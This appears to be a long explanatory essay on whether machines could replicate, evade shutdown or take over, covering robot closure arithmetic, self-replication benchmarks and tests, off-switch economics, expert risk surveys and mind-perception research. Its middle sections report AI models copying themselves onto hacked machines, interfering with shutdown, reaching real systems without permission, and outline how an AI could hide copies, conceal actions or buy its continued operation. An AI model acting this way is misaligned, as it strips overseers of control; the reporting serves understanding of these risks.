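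Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots at MIT, which look and move like large inchworms, also start with finished parts. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* explains that a computer program works out how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to work on the structure, copy itself or build a bigger robot. No human has to direct the copying, but somebody has to make the parts beforehand. Lipson told the magazine that runaway copying is not a problem as long as robots depend on ready-made parts. He added that robots might one day make their parts from materials that other robots had collected.

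Lipson's more recent robots grow instead of copying themselves. In "Robot Metabolism", a 2025 paper, he and colleagues at Columbia University described robots made of motorised bars with magnetic ends. A pyramid-shaped robot added a spare bar as a walking stick and then went downhill about two thirds faster. The researchers supplied the bars ready-made, each with its own battery and electronics.

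Industry has come closer to using robots to make robots. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory designed to produce up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and planned to use some of its own humanoids on the production line. But a robot that helps on a production line isn't copying itself, because it depends on the rest of the factory and its suppliers.

### From a thousand robots to a billion

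Closure matters so much because robots that can make nearly everything they need could multiply quickly. If 1,000 such robots doubled in number every six months, they would double 20 times in ten years, reaching 1,000 × 2²⁰, or about 1.05 billion. That is roughly 250 times the number of robots now working in industry.

Now suppose each robot needs 3 kg of parts that only human factories can make. The last doubling adds about 524 million robots, which would need about 1.6 million tonnes of these parts in six months, or more than 8,000 tonnes a day.

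The human factories might not keep up. The last column of the table shows what happens if they can deliver only 10,000 tonnes a year, in equal amounts every six months, and nobody stores parts for later.

| Time | Robots, with as many parts as they need | Outside parts for the latest doubling | Robots, with at most 10,000 tonnes of parts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16,000 | 24 tonnes | 16,000 |
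| 5 years | 1.02 million | 1,536 tonnes | 1.02 million |
| 8 years | 65.5 million | 98,000 tonnes | 10.4 million |
| 10 years | 1.05 billion | 1.6 million tonnes | 17 million |

The limit makes no difference for the first five and a half years. After that, the robots can build only about 1.7 million more every six months, however many are available to do the work. Growth changes from doubling to simple addition, and the total after ten years is about 60 times smaller than it would be without the limit.

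Seventeen million robots is still a lot, and the owners of the human factories might expand them if they were paid to. The example also assumes that nothing breaks and that there is always enough energy and raw material. But it shows that a closure of 95% doesn't give a population of robots 95% of the growth, because in the long run the population can grow only as fast as the factories supply the other 5%.

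### Software copies more easily

Copying a program takes almost no material because the computer it is copied onto already exists. A *worm* is a program that spreads from one computer to another without human help. In 2003, the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute.

Joy knew about worms but thought that copying on a computer network could at worst disable a machine or bring down the network. That was more reassuring in 2000, when less depended on networks. In 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

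Spreading like this is harder for an AI model. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) define a working replica as the model's weights, its code and the environment it runs in. Copying the weights is like copying any other very large file. To keep the copy running, the model also needs a powerful enough computer, a way to pay for it or break into it, and a way to avoid being noticed and removed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, divides the problem into four abilities:

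- getting hold of the model's own weights
- getting money or computing power
- setting up a working copy on another computer
- keeping the copy running and out of human control

The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of 9. But a score of 50% means an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a model could score 50% while succeeding only about 7% of the time, if the attempts are independent. All the models failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

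Progress has been quick. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these types of task, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They were better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute's tests were simplified, and it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. Even a model with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has only about a 35% chance of completing all ten.

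In 2026, models began to complete every step of self-replication in tests. Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiments, told models to break into other computers and copy themselves there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Some of the copies then attacked another computer.

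Palisade had deliberately given the target computers security flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that such large files would be hard to hide as they moved across a company's network. One model's weight file was about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Over a 100-megabit connection, each copy would take more than two and a half hours to send.

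Smaller models are easier to move and can run on cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with models that anyone can download. The researchers ran one of Google's small models, slowly, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Each box ran a piece of the model because no single box had enough memory for all of it.

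In a separate test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

They expect the number of devices infected by such a program to double every few days, which is very slow compared with Slammer. But if the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a million in two months, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody stopped the program.

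Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the researchers' own software had started the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines did not require a password. His objections are a good reason not to treat the eight-device test as evidence that a model could break into a stranger's television. Palisade's models did have to break in, but only to computers with flaws planted for the test. Neither test shows that a model would try to spread without instructions. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly notes that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would copy itself spontaneously.

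An AI agent might also spread without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators* points out that a few small text files define an agent like OpenClaw, which uses a language model to do its thinking. Copying those files is easy, and the new agent can use the same model over the internet. But it depends on the model's provider, which can close its account.

### Copying and improving are different

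Popular essays often treat copying and improving as one step. Joy wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only a small step to a robot that could make "evolved copies of itself". Wright made a similar jump in 2010. But a program can copy itself many times without improving, as Slammer did.

Machines can also improve designs without copying themselves. In 2015, researchers at the University of Cambridge described a "mother" robot that built small crawling robots from one to five motorised cubes, tested them and used the best designs as the starting point for the next generation. Fumiya Iida, one of the researchers, reports in the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* that the best robots of the last generation moved twice as fast as the best of the first. The small robots could not build anything, and the mother robot never built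 a copy of itself.

AI companies are pursuing a similar kind of improvement, which does not require a model to escape. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes *recursive self-improvement* as a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves. One skill this requires is checking existing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later on a test of reproducing published papers' results from their code and data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 there would probably be an AI that could make a better version of itself entirely on its own, though a person would still have to ask it to.

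Copying can also lead to improvement. If copies differ slightly and the better ones make more copies, the population improves even though no machine set out to improve anything. Von Neumann's machines could evolve this way. Anthropic's experiments included a simpler version, in which small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The later models were no more capable but had better instructions.

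A takeover would not require machines to copy or improve themselves. Large numbers could help machines take control, but people might supply those numbers, as the customers do in *R.U.R.* Companies already run many copies of popular AI models because customers pay for them. People might also make all the improvements, if they keep building more capable systems until one can take control.

Joy's own essay includes a takeover that requires no copying and would work just as well with a single enormous computer. He quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that he found in a book by Kurzweil. The passage describes what researchers now call passive loss of control, in which people depend too much on machines to turn them off. Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but saw some merit in this reasoning.

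Some other stories do need machines to multiply. Joy also quotes Hans Moravec, who compared robots to the North American mammals that displaced most of South America's marsupials after the two continents joined. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries compete for matter, energy and space until people cannot afford to live. The industries would have to keep growing to do this, but they could grow by buying robots from ordinary factories.

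Neither copying nor improving would be enough for a takeover. Slammer spread around the world in minutes but gained no lasting power over anyone, and the Cambridge robot's designs got better only at crawling. But copying would make a dangerous system harder to get rid of, because people would have to find every copy to be sure it was gone.

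## Could people simply switch the machines off?

People can usually switch off an AI system if they know where it is running, notice that something is wrong and can manage without it. Today's AI also depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so it could not keep running for long without their help. But an off switch is much less useful against a program that runs in many places, or one that people can no longer do without.

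### What AI needs from people

Rosalind Picard said in 2004, almost as an afterthought, that "we can always just pull the plug." Her main reason for not worrying, according to Popular Science, was that nobody could even build a machine as smart as a dog. AI has improved enormously since then, so her reassurance now depends more on whether people could switch the machines off.

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece from September 2026, makes a stronger case that people could switch the machines off. AI needs electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and long supply chains, many of which are scarce or fragile. In most situations, people could therefore stop a machine by cutting the power, turning off the cooling or disconnecting the network.

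According to the article, a truly intelligent machine would know that destroying humanity would be self-defeating, at least for the foreseeable future. With nobody left to run the power stations or replace broken chips, the machine would soon fail too.

A clever machine's need for people is a good reason to doubt that it would exterminate them soon, but it doesn't rule out a takeover. A farmer needs cows but still controls them, and Samuel Butler's machines ruled the people they depended on.

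The argument also assumes that the machine can foresee the consequences of its actions. The greater concern in the article is less intelligent systems that pursue a narrow goal and have access to critical infrastructure. Such a system might damage the power grid it runs on because it doesn't understand the consequences.

### Ways around the off switch

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but a machine might not have to touch the switch at all.

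It could run in many places at once. Suppose people have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each copy of a program, and that each search succeeds or fails independently. The chance of stopping all *n* copies is then:

P(all stopped) = 0.99^n

If each copy has a 99% chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them is about 90% for 10 copies, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. The real odds may be better, because a clue that exposes one copy will often expose the others. The most capable models also need large computers that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. The model that Anthropic's researchers ran on cheap TV boxes was small and slow. For now, the copies that are easiest to hide are also the least dangerous, and people could tolerate a few of them for a while.

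To switch a machine off, people also have to notice that something is wrong. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models reached the internet from other companies' test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed, so the incidents don't show how an ordinary chatbot behaves. But they were unplanned, and in another case Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to hide its actions, making it even harder to catch.

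Even if people notice, they may depend on the system too much to stop it. A hospital could know exactly where the plug is and not dare to pull it. Suppose that switching a system off costs *C*, and that leaving it on carries a probability *p* of a much larger loss, *L*. If people compare the average costs, they should switch it off when:

p > C / L

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and switching the system off would cost $1 billion, switching it off is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 1%. If businesses come to rely on the system so heavily that switching it off would cost $30 billion, the chance has to be above 30%. So the more useful a system becomes, the more evidence of danger people will want before they switch it off.

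The company that bears the cost of switching its machines off may also fear that its competitors will keep theirs running. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first." He said this was because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

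But governments can overrule a company. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The order cut off a large group of users from products already on the market, though it didn't switch the models off.

A machine might also persuade or pay people to leave it running. The Live Science article expresses confidence that people could pull the plug, but it says advanced AI is most likely to gain control by influencing people, not by sending killer robots. Criminals already use networks to get money from strangers, and the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Many of the institute's forecasters expected AI-enabled deception to increase that figure. People organise those crimes, so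 they are not evidence that an AI could run such a scheme for itself. Bribing one technician would not be enough if a colleague could cut the power. But a useful system might not need to bribe anyone, because its customers would object to losing it.

Finally, the machine could wait until other machines can do the technicians' work. Killing people would then no longer be self-defeating, because the machine wouldn't need them. But AI companies keep replacing their models, so a machine that waited would have to pass its goal on to its successors without anyone noticing. It would also need much better robots.

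### Could robots keep the machines running?

To look after AI without human help, robots would have to repair data centres and power stations and eventually make new chips, which would require almost complete closure. Today's robots are a long way from this. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at what the best robots of any shape could do without human control in February 2026. Several of the tasks they looked at are similar to parts of a technician's job.

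| Task | What robots had done | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up varied goods in a warehouse | Working commercially, with over 99% reliability | Amazon's robot arm can hardly move around, and calls a person when it gets stuck |
| Sorting parcels | A humanoid sorted them for an hour with about 95% accuracy | About four times slower than a person |
| Plugging in cables | One robot succeeded every time with four types of rigid connector | It took 27 seconds each time, and no robot had tried to wire up the inside of a PC |
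| Unlocking a door with a key | One robot had done it | About five times slower than a person, and not tested on other locks |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | One robot held planks in position | A person did all the screwing |

Robots were much better at getting around. They already delivered food in several cities and inspected infrastructure in remote places. Rivière and Denain thought robots weren't used more widely mainly because few had shown they could handle new objects and places without a lot more training. A repair robot would face this difficulty constantly, since things break in unexpected ways.

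Robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Physical work would probably be easier for robots in a data centre, because engineers can design the building around them, while homes are unpredictable. Anthropic found that newer language models supervising robot arms were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. Their supervision still made the arms perform slightly worse overall, but the strongest models helped with tasks that the arms' own software could not manage alone.

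Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted 19,100 shipped worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a still higher Chinese figure from the head of an industry body. Such counts can differ partly because companies disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, complains that its rival Agibot includes robots with wheels.

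Most of these robots would be little help to a machine that wanted to replace its technicians. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), which uses the count of about 22,000, says 33.6% went into entertainment and 27% into research and data production, such as recording movements to train other robots. Another 19% guided people around public places. Only 12.8%, or about 2,800 robots, went into manufacturing.

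The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots installed in factories around the world in 2024, but only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were trying out humanoids in ones and twos, or at most a few dozen per factory.

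Shipments of humanoid robots roughly tripled in a year, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million to ship in 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more cautious about how soon such inventions will change the economy. Earlier technologies, from electricity in the home to shipping containers, took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape it. AI could make this faster, but even with a good robot design, people would still have to build the mines, factories and power stations that the robots were supposed to run.

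### Would a takeover need robots?

An army of robots is the takeover people know best from films, and it is probably the easiest kind to stop. Robots need charging, spare parts and ammunition, people would notice a war, and there are far too few capable robots to fight one. A machine could avoid some of these difficulties by taking over existing weapons, as Skynet does in the Terminator films, but it would still need people to maintain them.

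Software could instead act through people and computer networks. It might send money, threaten officials, or hire someone to do a job without explaining its purpose. A takeover would need bodies, but they could be human. Human dictators also rule through people who carry out their orders, rather than by physically overpowering millions themselves.

Keeping that kind of power would be difficult, because the software would depend on people who might change their minds and on a network they could disconnect. Killing everyone this way would be harder still. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a convincing case for extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive, even though people live in scattered places and very different conditions. A cyberattack that shut down banks and hospitals across a continent would be a disaster, but many people would survive,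 including those who hardly use the internet.

A takeover does not have to kill anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as a catastrophe in itself. It also considers the objection that losing power would matter less if the machines went on to create a good future. Even if people were happy under the machines' rule, they would have no way to change it if it stopped being good to them.

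### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any machine rebelling or even wanting power. Like the Live Science article, it starts from the fact that the system needs people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income is paid to people for their work. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer gets paid for working too.

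Governments also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, and could collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence has protected them, because they have never lived without it.

They then describe what could happen if AI became better and cheaper than people at almost everything:

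1. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that let AI decide.
2. Less money goes to workers, so strikes and boycotts lose their force, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
3. The companies that benefit use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to protect people's jobs.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less need of their citizens, and less reason to give them a say.

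People might not notice for a long time, because the economy could be booming. In the milder version, they live comfortably on benefits or investments but have little influence over what happens. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford the basics.

The off switch would still exist, but there would be no obvious moment to use it. Any company could turn off its own AI, but it would then lose its customers to a competitor. Everyone would have to stop together, and by then the people who wanted to stop might have too little money and influence to make everyone else stop. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

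*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But according to the Live Science article, a major AI-assisted cyberattack will probably make governments demand a pause, and advanced AI may turn out to be too expensive for what it does. The scenario also needs machines that can replace most manual workers, which today's robots cannot do. People who lost their jobs would still have their votes, so citizens could elect a government that protected them if they acted before the later steps had weakened them.

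This would be a passive loss of control on a very large scale, in which people agree to every step but few would have agreed to the result. It is debatable whether this would strictly be a takeover.

### How experts divide

The best-known survey on the subject is now mostly of historical interest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey was repeated in 2024, but in 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, still described the new results as "coming soon".

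Two newer studies asked different questions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and let them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Study | What the experts estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
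| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% (median) |
| Same survey | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 10% (median) |
| Same survey | The same outcome as in the first question, within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% (mean) |
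| Same study | The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI with the wrong goals | About 17% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if progress up to 2030 is slow | 2% (median) |
| Same panel | The same catastrophe, if progress up to 2030 is rapid | 10% (median) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The 2023 questions covered humanity losing power as well as dying out, although the headlines that Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes were about AI wiping out humanity.

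In the 2023 answers, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice as high as the one for extinction from AI in general. Extinction through loss of control can't be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each question, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the wording evidently affected the results.

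Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those worried about AI might have been keener to reply. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. That is fairly good evidence against this kind of bias, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at predicting the future. In 2023 they expected AI to be about 22 years away from proving theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals. Three years later, Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cited a Le Monde headline that quoted somebody saying OpenAI had "annihilated" their field.

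Some sceptics about a machine revolt think people are the greater danger, and both Selmer Bringsjord and Daniel Wolpert pointed to the humans behind harmful machines. The experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues leaned slightly the same way. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for AI with the wrong goals, assuming governments and companies took sensible precautions. That gap is too small to settle which danger is greater. The two can overlap, since a criminal could release a program that did far more than the criminal intended.

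Individual estimates can be much higher. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade." He considered the risk from existing models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stressed that he was giving his personal view, not the company's. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

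Hubinger's estimate is well above the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though he was describing a worse disaster. Assuming rapid progress, the institute's median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying by about 2036 at more than 10%.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving such numbers at all. When someone with Hubinger's job says 10%, most people assume it is an expert measurement, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. AI Impacts accepts that the researchers' guesses are unreliable, but replies that they at least show that some people who work on AI are worried, and that governments have to act on somebody's guesses anyway.

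Forecasters' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave people less time to adapt. They disagreed about the likelihood of a disaster that would kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

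## What makes a machine seem threatening?

Unlike AI researchers, who know something about how the machines work, most people have to judge a machine by how it looks and what they hear about it. Their reaction depends partly on the kind of mind they think it has. In experiments, machines that can feel make people uneasy, and machines that act on their own seem slightly more likely to do harm. People also tend to assume that a machine with feelings can act on its own.

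### Agency and experience

*Mind perception* is the degree to which people see a thing as able to think, act and feel, whether or not it can. A child who apologises to a teddy bear, for example, perceives a mind in it.

In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked what each could do and feel. The answers varied along two main dimensions. *Agency* is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself. *Experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, joy or hunger. An adult human has plenty of both, and a dog has a lot of experience but less agency. People rated the robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience about the same as a dead person's.

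The two dimensions affect moral judgements differently. People tend to blame things that can plan and to protect things that can feel.

More recent machines have not changed this picture much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans each rate about half of 26 things, 14 of which were AI systems. People thought ChatGPT could feel about as much pleasure and pain as a rock. Jennie, a robot dog, was rated highest of the AIs for experience, but still far below an ant. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was rated highest of the AIs for agency, at about the level of a chicken. Yet people held a self-driving Tesla, which they thought could feel almost nothing, about as morally responsible for causing harm as a chimpanzee.

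Talking to a machine doesn't necessarily make people think it can feel. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, asked members of the public to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. Beforehand, participants rated AI in general at 4.2 out of 7 for agency and 2.3 for experience. Afterwards, they rated the companion at 3.9 for agency and 2.3 for experience.

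### Machines that feel

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. He called this dip in liking the "uncanny valley". In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that a humanlike face is unnerving because it suggests that the robot can feel.

In one experiment, people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its face, while others saw it only from behind, with its wiring exposed. They rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.77 for those who saw the face and 1.32 for the others. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar was more able to feel, but no more able to plan.

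In their second experiment, which used no face, Gray and Wegner gave each of 45 people a description of a supercomputer as either ordinary but very powerful, able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions, or able to plan ahead and act independently. The feeling computer scored 3.27 for unease, compared with 1.36 for the independent one and 1.22 for the ordinary one.

Gray and Wegner then described a man who had lost part of his mind. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear scored 2.88, while a man who could not plan or make goals scored 1.98, hardly more than a normal man. They think people become uneasy when something violates their expectations. We expect people to have feelings and computers not to, so an unfeeling man and a frightened computer both seem wrong.

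The second and third experiments had only about 15 people for each description, and most were young. The feeling computer scored so much higher that chance is an unlikely explanation, but groups this small could easily miss a weaker effect of agency. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) did find an effect of agency in online experiments. Robots that could plan and control themselves seemed eerier than robots that were only tools, though robots that could feel seemed the eeriest.

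If expectations explain the unease, it may fade as people get used to machines that talk about their feelings. Gray and Wegner raised this as a question for later research ten years before ChatGPT was released.

### Machines that act alone

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) asked about danger rather than creepiness. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

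People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety and to what makes humans distinctive. They were also more opposed to robotics research. Psychologists call the first kind of threat a *realistic threat* and the second an *identity threat*. A robot surgeon, for example, might threaten a doctor's income and also make the doctor feel less special. Realistic threats often explained more of the change in attitudes than identity threats did.

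However, the description combined autonomy with disobedience, so some of the extra fear may have come from the disobedience. A robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route doesn't worry many people, but it might worry more of them if it ignored the stop button. The independent supercomputer in Gray and Wegner's experiment could plan and act, but nobody said that it would refuse an order, which may be one reason it unnerved people so little.

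### An assistant called Corion

To separate autonomy from sentience, researchers have to describe machines that have one without the other. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and plans before collecting the data.

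They began with three pilot studies, involving 374 people:

- In the first, 124 people explained what the two words meant. For autonomy, they wrote about independence, freedom, decisions and control. For sentience, they wrote about feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.
- In the second, 100 people ranked the abilities that belong to each idea. They associated autonomy with free will and choosing one's own goals. Sentience was mainly about feelings, but people also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence and, again, free will.
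- In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions for the main experiments.

The descriptions were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then gave up maths to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time. In the versions without these abilities, it could not turn itself on or could not feel the breeze.

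Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it might harm people or deserved respect. The first experiment varied only autonomy, and the second only sentience. The last two combined them, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

A common measure of the size of an effect is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers:

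d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised the perceived harm of AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). If answers were normally distributed and we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had read about the autonomous Corion would see AI as more harmful about 58% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

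Pauketat and colleagues used a different statistic, F, for the last two experiments. It converts to roughly d = 2√(F/N), where N is the number of people. In the third experiment, for example, F was 10.44 and N was 741, so d is about 0.24.

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (*d*) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (*d*) | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
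| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested | No clear change |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 | Higher when Corion was sentient |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | No clear effect | Slightly lower when Corion was sentient |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | No clear effect | No clear change |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, whereas sentience did so in only one. But the effect of autonomy was small, and it was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Autonomy also didn't make people more supportive of banning advanced AI. An example as mild as an assistant that reads about the weather may not be enough to change people's minds about a whole technology.

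The result for sentience is harder to interpret. In the second experiment, sentience raised perceived harm slightly more than autonomy had in the first. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what people assumed about autonomy. The descriptions in the second experiment didn't mention whether Corion could act independently, and people who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. When the descriptions in the last two experiments covered both abilities, people still thought the sentient Corion was a little more autonomous, but the difference was much smaller, and sentience no longer had a clear effect on perceived harm.

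This explanation fits the results, but it isn't the only one. Pauketat and colleagues note that they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI. They also wondered whether the words "autonomy" and "sentience" themselves affected the results, but removing these labels in the fourth experiment did not bring back the effect of sentience. The result of the second experiment may also have been partly due to chance.

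People also infer sentience from autonomy, though less strongly than the reverse. In the first experiment, people who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience 30 points higher. In the last two, describing Corion as sentient still had a larger effect on its perceived autonomy (*d* a little over 0.4) than describing it as autonomous had on its perceived sentience (about 0.25).

The evidence that sentience does more than autonomy to make people think AI deserves good treatment comes mainly from the third experiment, where its effect was about 0.41, compared with 0.22 for autonomy. In the fourth, the effects were 0.28 and 0.24, and in the first two, autonomy had the larger effect. The unfair boss may also have made everyone more sympathetic to Corion than an ordinary day at work would have.

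Pauketat and colleagues found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across all the reactions they measured (0.90 compared with 0.70). Those reactions included how much of a mind people saw in Corion, which sentience affected far more than it affected fear, so the larger average doesn't mean that sentience is more frightening.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 people chosen to represent US adults more closely. The Prolific users felt less threatened by AI and were more familiar with it. This difference matters less for the Corion experiments than for an opinion poll, because the experiments compared Prolific users with each other. But people who know less about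 AI might react more strongly to the same descriptions.

### Creepy and dangerous are different

Gray and Wegner found that people were more bothered by a machine that could feel than by one that acted on its own, while the Corion experiments gave more consistent evidence that autonomy makes AI seem harmful. These results are compatible because unease and perceived threat are different reactions. Someone may shiver at a realistic waxwork, which can't move, but feel relaxed in a car, which is much more dangerous.

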